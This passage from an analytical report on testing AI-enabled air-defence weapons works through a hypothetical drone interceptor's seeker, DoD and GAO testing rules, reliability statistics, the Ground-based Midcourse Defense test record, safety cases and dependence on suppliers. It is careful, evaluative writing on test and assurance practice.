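Thirty encounters in each cell would make 19,440 encounters, which would take 972 days of flying at 20 a day. This matrix also puts all birds in one category. With three kinds of drone, four of bird and three of light aircraft, it would have 2,160 cells.

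Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering combinations of only a few conditions at a time. Eighteen well-chosen cells are enough to include every pair of settings, such as a bird in low sun or rain at night. But they can include at most 18 of the 27 combinations of object, background and light, so they could easily miss a fault that appears only with a light aircraft against cloud in low sun.

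Testers of conventional equipment can often interpolate between test results. If a radar works at 200 m and 600 m, it probably works at 400 m. But Department of Defense guidance on developmental testing warns that trained models often respond chaotically to small changes in input, and that no underlying theory describes their behaviour between test points.

It therefore makes sense for planners to run most of the cells in simulation and save flights for those where an error would do the most harm or where the simulator is least reliable. They should also report each cell separately. If the seeker mistook every light aircraft for a drone when viewing one from the front, against cloud and in low sun, it would fail in only 8 of the 648 cells and could still score 98.8% overall.

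### Auditing the data

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, describes four sets of data. Developers use training data to teach the model and validation data to adjust its settings. Developers and testers share a test set. The testers also keep an independent set that the developers never see. It must share no examples with the other sets, and it should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs as well as ordinary ones.

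The independent set matters because developers who repeatedly check a model against the same images end up tuning it to those images. Splitting video at random can make the set less independent. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second contains 300 nearly identical pictures. If software divides them randomly between the training and independent sets, the test contains almost nothing new, even though no picture appears twice. Testers should instead separate the footage by flight, place and season.

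An audit can also find shortcuts that the model could learn from the data. If the developers filmed most birds over a lake and most drones over fields, the model could score well by recognising water. Auditors should count the examples in each cell of the matrix and ask a second group to relabel a sample. If the two groups disagree on 3% of the labels, the data cannot support a claimed error rate of 0.1%. The Department of Defense manual also requires data cards, which are short documents that explain where the data came from and how people labelled it.

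Even a clean audit does not reveal what the model learned from the data.

### Testing the model alone

The testers next run the model on the independent set, without an interceptor. These invented results cover 1,000 encounters with each type of object:

| Actual object | Labelled drone | Labelled bird | Labelled light aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone | 960 | 35 | 5 |
| Bird | 30 | 965 | 5 |
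| Light aircraft | 2 | 8 | 990 |

The model's recall, the share of real drones that it labels as drones, is 96%. Its precision, the share of its drone labels that are correct, is about 97% (960 ÷ 992). Neither figure separates the 30 false labels on birds, which would waste interceptors, from the two on light aircraft, which could get people killed. An assessor needs the full table, and a separate one for each important cell of the matrix.

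The table should count encounters rather than pictures. A camera might take 90 pictures of one bird in three seconds, and if the bird looks like a drone in the first picture, it will probably look like one in the next. Counting each picture as a separate trial makes the evidence appear much stronger than it is.

The Department of Defense manual also warns that training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models. Developers should therefore train the seeker's model several times and report all the results. If mistakes about light aircraft range from 2 to 15 per thousand across these models, the table describes the best one and is less useful for predicting how the next retrained version will behave.

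Testing the model alone doesn't show what the interceptor will do with a label. For example, it would not have shown that van Hamersveld and colleagues' interceptor treated doubtful detections the same as confident ones.

### Simulation and real hardware

In simulation, the model receives a radar position, chooses a target and steers a virtual interceptor. Testers can run every cell many times and change one condition while keeping the rest fixed. They can also put a light aircraft next to an attack drone without endangering a pilot. The manual calls for simulating infrequent and dangerous conditions.

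A simulator contains only what its programmers thought to include. If every simulated bird flaps its wings at the same rate, the seeker may identify all of them and then mistake a real gliding buzzard for a drone. *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020), the Pentagon's general rule on testing, requires the intended user or an appropriate agency to verify, validate and accredit any simulation that supports an acquisition decision. The best evidence that a simulator is accurate comes from comparing flight results with predictions that developers recorded beforehand. Matching old flights is less convincing, because developers may have adjusted the simulator to fit them.

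Testers then put the real seeker and flight computer on a bench and feed them simulated scenes, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. This can expose overheating, bad connections and delays. If the interceptor and drone approach each other at a combined 150 m/s, a delay of 0.2 seconds puts the seeker's distance estimate off by 30 m.

Bench tests also show whether the model's behaviour changed when engineers shrank it to fit the interceptor's small processor. An assessor can ask the testers to run the independent images again on the bench and list every label that differs. But a projected scene cannot reproduce the full brightness of the sun, and a seeker on a bench doesn't collect dirt on its lens.

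### Flights and live fire

Testers can get many real encounters cheaply by carrying the seeker under another aircraft without launching an interceptor. This is the safest way to test the seeker against light aircraft, since nobody can fire at an aircraft with people on board. Testers cannot control where birds fly, so they have to go where birds gather and record what they meet, and some cells of the matrix will probably stay empty.

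Real launches add data on the last few seconds of flight, when the weapon's view changes fastest and the airframe turns hardest. They also show whether a hit destroys the target. In US usage, "live-fire testing" covers only how well a weapon destroys its target and how well it survives attack.

Launches are expensive, so a programme may have only ten, and two failures make a large difference. If the developers blame both failures on the test range, they may report eight successes out of eight instead of eight out of ten. The test plan should therefore define what counts as an invalid attempt before the first launch, and an assessor should see the records of every attempt, including invalid ones. Even if every launch succeeds, there may be too few launches to support the claimed success rate.

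The records also need to show which version of the seeker flew. If engineers retrain the model halfway through the trials, the results from the two halves are for different versions of the seeker. The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to explain when and how often models are trained, including during test events.

### Ordinary crews and a thinking opponent

Operational testing needs soldiers who have taken only the normal training course, because the engineers who built the seeker know its weak points and may avoid them without thinking. Testers using the manual assess whether users can predict what the system will do, even when it leaves its operating envelope, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They might find that a crew launches every interceptor as soon as the radar shows a track, at distances where the seeker cannot yet identify anything.

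The opposing team should be free to choose its own tactics and to try again after a failure, because a scripted raid tests the defence only against tactics the planners already had in mind. The team could send drones through flocks of birds at dawn, or along a route that light aircraft use. For AI-enabled weapons, the manual also requires tests of evasion, which means deceiving the model with misleading inputs, and of data poisoning, which means tampering with the data used to train or test it.

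The opposing team has days to find a weakness, whereas a real enemy has months and may have captured an interceptor to study. An assessor should therefore ask what the team knew about the seeker, which tactics the exercise rules prohibited, and whether the manufacturer's engineers were helping the crew. If the team knew nothing about the seeker and found no weakness in two days, the result is weak evidence of how the seeker would perform in a war.

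### What US rules require

Instruction 5000.89 requires developmental, operational and live-fire testing. Developmental testing helps engineers find faults and check specifications. For each phase, the main plan must set objectives, conditions for starting and finishing, and the resources needed. It must also link the tests to the decisions they will inform, so that the relevant results arrive before a production decision. DOT&E must approve operational test plans in writing for weapons on its oversight list.

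In December 2024 the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) replaced the older instruction's material on operational and live-fire testing. Manual 5000.101 took effect the same day and added the rules specific to AI. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The manual would cover the seeker in the example but not a learned autopilot like Gaudet's, even if both were in the same interceptor. Testers would still have to test the autopilot, but without procedures written for it.

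The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.87* (2020) governs the software acquisition pathway, a faster route for buying software, including software embedded in weapons. Under Department of Defense guidance, programmes on this pathway must deliver a first usable version within a year of committing funds, and new capabilities at least once a year after that. They must also use automated testing as much as possible, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*.

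Automation suits the early stages, because computers can rerun the model tests and simulations every night. It speeds up flights and crew trials much less, so programme managers under pressure to meet a yearly deadline may be tempted to cut those. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.89 partly guards against this by requiring a plan for testing embedded software with its hardware, including on a system that represents the production version.

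### Pass marks for a seeker whose output varies

A trained seeker will be right in some encounters and wrong in others, so its acceptance rule has to specify how often it may be wrong, about what, and in which conditions. A route planner built from conventional software, by contrast, either finds a valid route or doesn't, and it gives the same result whenever it is run on the same inputs.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the software pathway helps programme offices write such rules. They took two invented programmes, a targeting aid with trained models and a conventional flight planner, through the pathway's planning documents. They rated the guidance on five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. For the targeting aid, the guidance was explicit only on testing, and partial on data, cybersecurity and traceability,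 updates, and human oversight.

Testing got the better rating only because Lugo and Davis counted separate CDAO guidance, which covers AI-specific measures and how performance changes across the operating envelope. The core instructions, 5000.87 and 5000.89, are less specific about acceptance rules for systems whose output varies. A programme office that doesn't find the CDAO guidance could easily set a pass mark meant for ordinary software.

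One analyst assigned all the ratings, and the programmes were imaginary, so the results are an informed reading of the rules, not evidence of what real offices do. The study's list of governing documents also omits Manual 5000.101. The manual narrows the gap by requiring measures such as precision and recall and instructing testers to account for variation between training runs, but each programme still decides how much variation is acceptable.

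An adequate rule for the seeker might require that, in every cell, it recognise at least 90% of drones and mistake no more than one light aircraft in 1,000 for a drone. The rule would also state how confident the testers must be in those figures and how many separately trained models must pass. If the contract required only "95% accuracy", the government might have to accept the seeker that scored 98.8% but mistook every light aircraft for a drone in one set of conditions.

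New guidance on testing continues to be published. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists a February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, and the Department of Defense (2025) issued another in September for autonomous systems. However, programmes are generally free to ignore guidance, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concentrated on binding policy when it reviewed weapons testing.

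### What the auditors found in December 2025

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared test policies with four practices of companies that develop complex products quickly. These companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles and ask users for feedback throughout. They also use digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of a product, and digital threads, which link the data about its design.

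Pentagon policies for software and urgent needs included some of these practices. The policies for major weapons and for the "middle tier" (projects meant to take two to five years) largely did not, although those two pathways account for most weapons spending. The services' own policies added little, and GAO found the same gaps in the planning documents of the programmes it selected.

The auditors made 13 recommendations, most of which would write these practices into Pentagon and service policies. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. MeriTalk reports that the rejected recommendation was for the Navy to require test plans with a formal process for continuing user input. The Navy replied that its programmes already consult fleet operators and others when they define missions, measures and test conditions. Consulting users at that stage isn't enough, because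 they often discover a system's faults only after trying it. GAO still considers all 13 valid.

Involving testers early would be the most useful change for the seeker. Testers who join before training begins can set aside footage for the independent set that they might otherwise have to collect again. Digital twins would also help, but they need the same checks against real flights as any other simulator. GAO was mainly concerned with how testing could help deliver weapons faster, and a programme office that followed all 13 recommendations would still have to decide how many misidentified light aircraft to accept.

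In November 2025, while the Pentagon was reviewing GAO's draft, the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to streamline test requirements and reduce test oversight. GAO did not assess this order. Bringing testers in earlier and repeating tests more often would speed up development by finding faults sooner. Reducing oversight might also save time, but it would leave fewer people to notice a weak test, and GAO reports that DOT&E has already lost many of its civilian staff.

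### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the US homeland, has to connect many sensors and weapons that the services bought separately. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the programme's first two large tests concentrated on command-and-control software and new links between sensors and weapons. One took place in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said the tests covered the largest ranges the military had ever used for this purpose.

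Tests like these can show whether a track from one service's radar reaches another service's launcher in time and in a form that its software can use. They don't show whether the track belongs to a warhead or a decoy unless they include realistic decoys, and the officials did not say whether these tests did. Gibson said the programme aims "to learn where failure is", but the public account doesn't describe any failures.

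The space-based interceptors are at an earlier stage. Twelve companies are competing to build them, and General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, described four "gates" in Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*:

1. Complete a design and test its components.
2. Build something that can go into space.
3. Prove that it works in space.
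4. Prove that it works as part of Golden Dome.

The Pentagon will wait until after the fourth gate to decide whether the interceptors are affordable, whether it can build enough of them and whether to start production. In August 2026 Guetlein said that the first gate had just closed and that all the companies seemed likely to continue, though he had not seen the results. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that all 12 companies have moved on to the second gate and that flight tests of prototype interceptors should begin in 2027.

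If all 12 competitors pass, either the companies are very good or the gate was easy, and an outsider can't tell which without the pass marks. The first gate is close to the bench stage of the seeker's tests, so a company could pass it with good components and still build an interceptor that misses. Guetlein described the later gates briefly and did not mention ordinary crews or an opponent trying to defeat the system, although the fourth gate might include both.

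Guetlein also wants operators to be able to choose how much of the process is automated, "from none to fully automated". Even three settings would triple the seeker's 648 cells to 1,944, and testers would also have to check what happens when a crew changes the setting during an attack.

An announcement that a weapon had autonomously defeated every threat in a test would need careful reading. If the weapon were a laser, for example, "every threat" could mean three slow drones in clear weather, which would be little evidence that it could stop a large raid in fog. "Autonomously" could mean that the software selected the targets, or only that it kept the beam on a target that a person had chosen. If no friendly aircraft or birds were present, the test also could not show whether the weapon would fire at them by mistake.

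Few outsiders can answer such questions about Golden Dome, because the Pentagon has published neither the system's design nor detailed test results. It has good reason to keep some of this secret, since an enemy who learned that a sensor performs badly in low sun could choose to attack at dawn. But it could publish how many attempts each test included, how many the testers declared invalid and whether an independent office approved the test plan, without revealing the conditions in which the sensors perform badly.

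## Judging whether the evidence is enough

Ten hits in ten launches do not prove that an interceptor is reliable, because one that hits only three times in four would still achieve this in about one of every 18 sets of ten launches. Assessors can use statistics to work out how much a run of successes proves about reliability under the conditions tested. For other conditions, they need different kinds of evidence and a way to combine them.

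### The zero-failure rule

Let R be the chance that a system works in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Testers want that chance to be small for any system worse than the one they claim to have, because otherwise a bad system could easily pass by luck. To claim reliability R with confidence C, they therefore need

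*Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)*

For 90% reliability at 95% confidence, this is −3.00 ÷ −0.105, or 28.4, so the system needs 29 successes without a failure. If testers allow one failure, they have to add the chance of exactly one failure to Rⁿ, and the number of trials rises:

| Reliability claimed at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure allowed |
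|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The 95% means that a system less than 90% reliable would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being at least 90% reliable.

Good systems often fail such tests too. A system that is 95% reliable has only a 23% chance of succeeding in 29 straight trials, so its developers will be tempted to ask for another try. But if testers plan 29 trials and are willing to add 17 more after a single failure, to use the 46-trial rule, a system that is only 90% reliable has a 7% chance of passing overall instead of 5%. To avoid raising that chance, the testers have to choose the rule before the first trial.

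The formula also shows why a reported success is weak evidence without the number of trials. After a Golden Dome test in June 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that an autonomous system had defeated every threat, according to ETV Bharat's *Full Mission Success* (2026). He described the number of threats only as "a multitude". Defeating three out of three would demonstrate 37% reliability at 95% confidence, and defeating thirty out of thirty would demonstrate 90%.

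Testers need far more trials to show that an error is rare. To show that the hypothetical seeker mistakes no more than one light aircraft in 1,000 for a drone, they need 2,995 encounters without a mistake. A third of the 648 cells in its test matrix involve light aircraft, so testing each of those cells separately would take nearly 650,000 encounters. Testers would have to pool cells and assume that the seeker behaves similarly in all of them, or find another kind of evidence.

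### The Ground-based Midcourse Defense record

Expensive interceptors rarely get even 29 trials. Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the US system for stopping a small attack by long-range missiles, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each carries a "kill vehicle" that separates from its rocket in space and steers into the warhead.

The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) gives what seems to be the latest official total, 12 successful intercepts in 19 attempts since 1999. That is a success rate of 63%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 38% to 84%.

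The total of 12 intercepts in 19 attempts doesn't quite add up, because the same record lists eight failures, which would make 20 attempts. Missile Defense Agency (2018) counted 10 intercepts in 18 attempts. A 2019 test then used two interceptors, and the agency apparently counted it as two intercepts but one attempt. Counting each test once gives 11 successes in 19.

The Missile Defense Agency announced another hit in December 2023 in *FTG-12 (Flight Test Ground-Based Midcourse Defense-12)* (2023). American Machinist (2023) called it the programme's 13th intercept, which matches the agency's way of counting. Counted by tests, the record is then 12 successes out of 20, with an interval for the success rate from 36% to 81%. The American Physical Society (APS, 2025) counts 11 successes in 20 tests, which makes little difference.

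These calculations treat all 20 tests as trials of one system, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), the first ten used prototype and substitute parts. Excluding those ten improves the record to seven successes in ten tests but widens the interval to between 35% and 93%. The last four tests all succeeded, which would demonstrate 47% reliability if the decision to count only those four had been made in advance. Using all 20 tests gives an assessor more evidence, but some of it comes from interceptors that partly differ from the current ones, so the assessor should probably report results both with and without the earlier tests.

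More launches are unlikely to settle the matter. APS puts the cost of a GMD test at $200 million to $300 million, so 29 tests would cost $5.8 billion to $8.7 billion. At the past rate of 20 tests in 25 years, they would take 36 years. A replacement interceptor is due for its first test flight in 2029, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, and it will start with no test record. APS reports a plan to buy 21 of these interceptors for deployment and ten for testing. Even if all ten hit their targets, they would demonstrate only 74% reliability.

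Commanders can compensate by firing several interceptors at each target, and APS describes plans to fire four or five. If each interceptor has a 60% chance of stopping the target and failures are independent, four interceptors will stop it 97% of the time. That falls to about 80% if a shared fault defeats the whole salvo in one attack out of five, even if each interceptor's overall chance is still 60%. A shared fault is plausible because the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster in three of GMD's eight failed tests.

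### Why the formula is too generous to trained systems

At least five of GMD's eight failures look like hardware faults, including a broken sensor cooler and a silo arm that didn't retract. Such faults vary from one interceptor to the next, so each launch provides new evidence. Copies of a trained seeker, however, all contain the same model, so they tend to make the same mistake when given the same scene. Launching 29 copies at similar targets in similar weather is therefore closer to repeating one trial than to running 29 independent ones.

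Statisticians have a standard correction for test encounters that are not independent. Suppose the seeker succeeds in all 60 encounters, ten on each of six flights. If the encounters were independent, they would demonstrate 95% reliability. If encounters on the same flight have a correlation of 0.5, because they share the same light and background, the 60 are equivalent to only about 11 independent ones and demonstrate 76%. Adding flights on different days would help much more than adding encounters to the same six flights.

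The formula also assumes that testers draw their trials from the conditions the system will face in use. APS reports that in every successful GMD intercept, the timing let the kill vehicle see a sunlit target against a dark background. When tests included decoys, the decoys were designed to be much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and engineers gave the interceptor this information beforehand. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures. The success rate therefore describes performance under favourable conditions, and more tests of the same kind would only measure that performance more precisely.

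An enemy will look for the conditions that testers left out. Suppose a seeker hits 99% of targets in the tested conditions but only 40% in low sun, which the tests omitted. It has a 75% chance of passing the 29-trial test, but if the enemy attacks only at dawn, the seeker's reliability in combat will be 40%.

Pentagon testers are cautious in their overall verdict on GMD for similar reasons. The fiscal year 2025 edition of DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* credits GMD with a demonstrated capability against "a small number" of missiles with "simple countermeasures". This describes what GMD has done and roughly under which conditions, but not how often it would succeed.

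Combat provides more realistic conditions, and DOT&E says that analysing real engagements has been highly valuable for improving software and tests. But someone still has to record how often the system fails. DOT&E says it has no access to the Army data it would need to assess Patriot, which has defended Ukraine against Russian attacks.

### What simulation can add

DOT&E lists range safety, security, cost and logistics among the limits on live testing, so simulations have to supply much of the missing evidence. Their value depends on how well live shots have confirmed them, and running more simulations doesn't change that.

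Suppose 10,000 simulated interceptions give a hit rate of 95%. The sampling error is less than half a percentage point, so the estimate looks precise. Testers then fire ten real interceptors in the same conditions. If only seven hit, the simulator is probably too optimistic, because a system that was truly 95% reliable would hit seven or fewer times in only about 1% of such tests.

Nine hits in ten shots would fit the simulation's 95% hit rate well, but an interceptor that was only 75% reliable would also hit at least nine times in 24% of such trials. Ten shots can expose a very bad simulator, but they can't confirm that 95% is right. A million more simulation runs would reduce the sampling error almost to zero without showing whether the simulator is accurate.

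Testers can learn more from the same ten shots by comparing the simulator's recorded predictions with measurements such as the range at first detection, the steering commands and the closest distance to the target. If every real interceptor passes half a metre further from its target than predicted, the simulator has an error, even if all ten shots count as hits. Correcting that error might matter a great deal against a smaller target. Even close agreement in ten dry daylight launches would be weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for rain at night.

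Official reports describe several simulations that testers would not accept. The fiscal year 2024 edition of DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* calls the current missile-defence simulations "not adequate to conduct operational assessments". It also describes an Army assessment of a new radar that consisted entirely of a three-day simulated air battle. The Army had not accredited the models (formally accepted them for that use), and DOT&E judged the assessment inadequate.

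A year later, DOT&E reported that independent accreditation had sped up but that significant gaps remained. Testers still lacked an accredited model of Patriot and validated models of the debris from an interception, which can confuse the sensors guiding the next shot. The Missile Defense Agency had also stopped funding a digital simulation of the whole defence, and DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without one. It recommends live interceptions of realistic targets before running the simulations that count as formal evidence, so that testers can check the models against the results.

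### Proofs about networks and monitors in flight

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a neural network cannot produce a forbidden output for any input in a stated range. In a common type of network, each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. For any given choice of which units output zero, the whole network reduces to simple linear equations that a program can solve. The program works through the possible choices, ruling out large groups at once, until it finds a counterexample or proves that none exists.

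The best-known early result concerns an experimental system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) examined the system's 45 small networks, each with 300 such units and five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. They also found a case in which a network broke an intended rule, and some of their checks ran out of time.

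Later tools can handle much larger networks, but they mostly prove narrower properties, such as that slightly changing the brightness of one particular image won't change its label. A seeker image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 inputs instead of five. The greater difficulty is that nobody can define a light aircraft in terms of pixels, so there is no complete rule to prove. Verification is therefore more promising for a learned autopilot, whose inputs are a few physical quantities, than for a trained seeker.

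A run-time monitor lets the complicated software run but checks for signs of danger in flight and hands control to a simpler system when it detects one. On an interceptor with a learned autopilot like Gaudet's, the monitor could switch to the standard autopilot whenever the network's commands would exceed the airframe's limits. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor and the fallback are safe, which is much easier than proving that the network is.

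The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the network. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving at least ten pilots. The system deals with one danger, has a good map of it, and always has a simple manoeuvre that makes the aircraft safer.

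Monitoring an interceptor is harder. A monitor can easily detect that the seeker has had no detection for two seconds, but if the seeker labels a light aircraft as a drone with high confidence, the monitor can detect the error only if it has a separate source of information. It must also do so early enough for the interceptor to turn away. If the interceptor can turn at about 2 g and must pass at least 50 m from the aircraft, then at a closing speed of 150 m/s it must begin turning about 335 m away. A monitor that can distinguish the aircraft from a drone only at 200 m would be too late.

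Monitors also interrupt shots that would have succeeded. A monitor that switched too readily to the standard autopilot would lose most of the improvement that Gaudet's learned autopilot achieved against weaving targets. Developers should report how often the monitor intervened wrongly, as well as how often it prevented an accident.

### A safety case for the seeker

Test results, simulations, proofs and monitors provide evidence about different things, so an assessor cannot just add them up. British military safety standards require a safety case, which is a structured argument that links this evidence to one claim about a stated use.

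Suppose the claim for the interceptor drone is that, when defending one particular airfield, it will attack a light aircraft in fewer than one launch in 10,000. A short safety case could divide this into four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The seeker mistakes no more than 6 light aircraft in 1,000 for drones | 2 mistakes in 1,000 independent encounters | Few of the encounters were in low sun against cloud |
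| A light aircraft comes into view in no more than 1 launch in 50 | Three months of local radar records | Rescue or evacuation flights would change the traffic |
| The interceptor breaks off when it loses its target | 40 flights without a failure | 40 successes demonstrate only 93% reliability |
| The fielded software is the version that was tested | Matching digital fingerprints of the files | Nobody has yet agreed what to retest after retraining |

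The figure in the first sub-claim is 6 rather than 2 because 2 mistakes in 1,000 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate slightly above 6 in 1,000. Multiplying this rate by one launch in 50 gives about 1.3 attacks per 10,000 launches. This cautious figure does not meet the claim, although the best estimate of 0.4 does.

The evidence is therefore not yet enough to support the claim in the safety case. The developers could collect data from more encounters, or the airfield could close the surrounding airspace to light aircraft for part of the day. If the closure halves the number of launches with an aircraft in view, the cautious figure falls to about 0.6 and the claim holds.

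The multiplication understates the risk if light aircraft are more likely to appear when the seeker is at its worst. If private pilots near this airfield tend to fly in the early morning, when the sun is low, the true risk could be several times higher. The table makes this problem easier to spot because the doubt about low sun appears directly above the traffic figures.

### Criticisms of safety cases

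Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that such arguments encourage confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Her criticism applies strongly to the seeker, because its developers chose the sub-claims and could easily leave out one they expected to fail.

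The other main criticism is that safety cases become paperwork. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and had left more than 40% of the hazards open. A careful safety case might have identified the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

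Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, in a shorter form that the people operating the aircraft would understand and use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, answer the charge of bias by making doubts part of the argument. Reviewers write down specific reasons why a claim might be false, and the people who wrote the case have to resolve each one or openly accept it. Recording doubts can become routine form-filling, and it helps only if the reviewers are independent and have time to investigate.

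There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, because nobody can easily compare similar weapons developed with and without them. The better argument for them is that somebody has to combine the evidence anyway, and writing the argument down at least lets others find the mistakes. An assessor can test whether a safety case is more than paperwork by asking what changed because of it. If its writers narrowed no claims and added no tests while working on it, they probably wrote it after the decision.

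### The risk of fielding and the risk of waiting

A commander doesn't always have to wait when the evidence falls short of a claim. In 2002 President George W. Bush's administration decided that the missile threat was urgent, set a 2004 deadline for GMD and excused the programme from the usual rule of testing before buying. APS reports that most of the interceptors entered service before their design had completed one successful interception, and that the agency has since made seven major attempts to fix the kill vehicle. An unreliable defence may still have been better than none against a single missile. But the decision put undetected faults into dozens of interceptors that cost about $70 million each.

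For the interceptor drone, a commander can measure both risks in expected deaths. Suppose testers want three more months, and the commander expects 300 attack drones to target the airfield in that time. The airfield's guns stop 80% of them, and adding the interceptors would raise this to 90%. Waiting would therefore let 30 more drones through. If each kills 0.1 people on average, waiting would lead to three more deaths.

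Fielding the interceptors would mean about 400 launches. If a light aircraft were in view in one launch out of 50, the seeker would encounter eight. At the cautious error rate of 6 in 1,000, it would attack about 0.05 aircraft on average, which means about 0.1 expected deaths with two people on board each aircraft. Even if the interceptors raised the interception rate by only two percentage points, waiting would lead to 0.6 expected deaths, several times the number from fielding.

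The commander also needs to know what error rate would reverse the answer. With these figures and the ten-point improvement, the two risks are equal if the seeker mistakes about 19% of light aircraft for drones. The overall error rate is far below that, but the rate in low sun against cloud could be far above it, because the tests hardly covered those conditions. The sensible decision may be to field the interceptors now, keep them on the ground in those conditions whenever light aircraft are flying, and use the three months to test the seeker on light aircraft in low sun against cloud.

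Equal numbers of expected deaths may not deserve equal weight. Unlike the people in a light aircraft, soldiers at the airfield have accepted some danger, so a commander may reasonably require the interceptors to save several lives for each one they put at risk. The statement to the commander should give that ratio separately from the estimates, so that disagreements about values are not mistaken for disagreements about evidence. The estimates for this airfield could read: "We expect 0.6 to 3 deaths if we wait three months, and up to 0.1 if we field the interceptors now. The second estimate assumes that the seeker's error rate in low sun is no higher than in our tests, which we have not shown."

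## Depending on a few suppliers

A system can pass every test and still stop working because one company changes its terms, its software or its prices. The Pentagon buys most of its advanced AI from a few companies, and some of them supply several parts of the same system.

### Who supplies what

| Layer | Main firms | Example of a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Google, xAI and, until 2026, Anthropic | Up to $200 million each, July 2025 |
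| Data and targeting platforms | Palantir | Army agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, August 2025 |
| Satellite links | SpaceX | Space Force programme worth up to $13 billion, shared with other firms |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Up to $9 billion between them, running to 2028 |
| Interceptors | Lockheed Martin, RTX | $9.8 billion to Lockheed Martin for 1,970 Patriot interceptors, September 2025 |

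Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. Palantir's software combines data from many sources for commanders, and the company supplies the main software for Maven, which helps people find targets.

Some companies supply more than one of these layers. Google sells the Pentagon both models and cloud computing. SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, so one company now owns both a satellite network and a frontier model. Other suppliers are hidden inside another company's product, as when Claude, Anthropic's language model, reached the Pentagon through partners' platforms. A programme office that lists only the companies it pays will miss some of the suppliers it depends on.

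How soon the loss of a supplier matters varies a great deal. If Lockheed Martin stopped work tomorrow, a Patriot battery could still fire the interceptors it has, and a shortage would develop over months. A headquarters that uses a language model over a network could lose access to it in seconds.

### Five ways dependence causes harm

A supplier may withdraw its product or limit what the military does with it. In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to steer naval drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. SpaceX had not activated the service there, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, refused an emergency request to activate it. He said agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had cut off working coverage, but later corrected this.

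Declining to extend a service is different from cutting it off during an attack, so the correction matters when judging Musk. It matters less to a military planner, who needs to know before launch where coverage ends. The United States had no agreed terms to enforce at the time, because the Pentagon did not sign a contract with SpaceX for its service in Ukraine until 2023.

A supplier can also replace a model that users access over the internet without telling them or changing its name. Suppose a headquarters tested a model on 1,000 intelligence summaries and found that it left out a warning in two of them. If the replacement leaves out a warning in 20, the staff will still be relying on the old error rate. The new summaries may well read better, which would make the decline harder to notice.

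Withheld data causes problems as early as testing. If the supplier won't reveal what it trained a model on, testers can't tell whether their test data is independent of the training data. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon didn't get the data rights it needed for earlier weapons, which reduced readiness and raised the cost of keeping them in service.

A supplier's service can fail even without a dispute. On 24 July 2025, a software failure took Starlink down around the world for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, reported that Starlink was down along the entire front.

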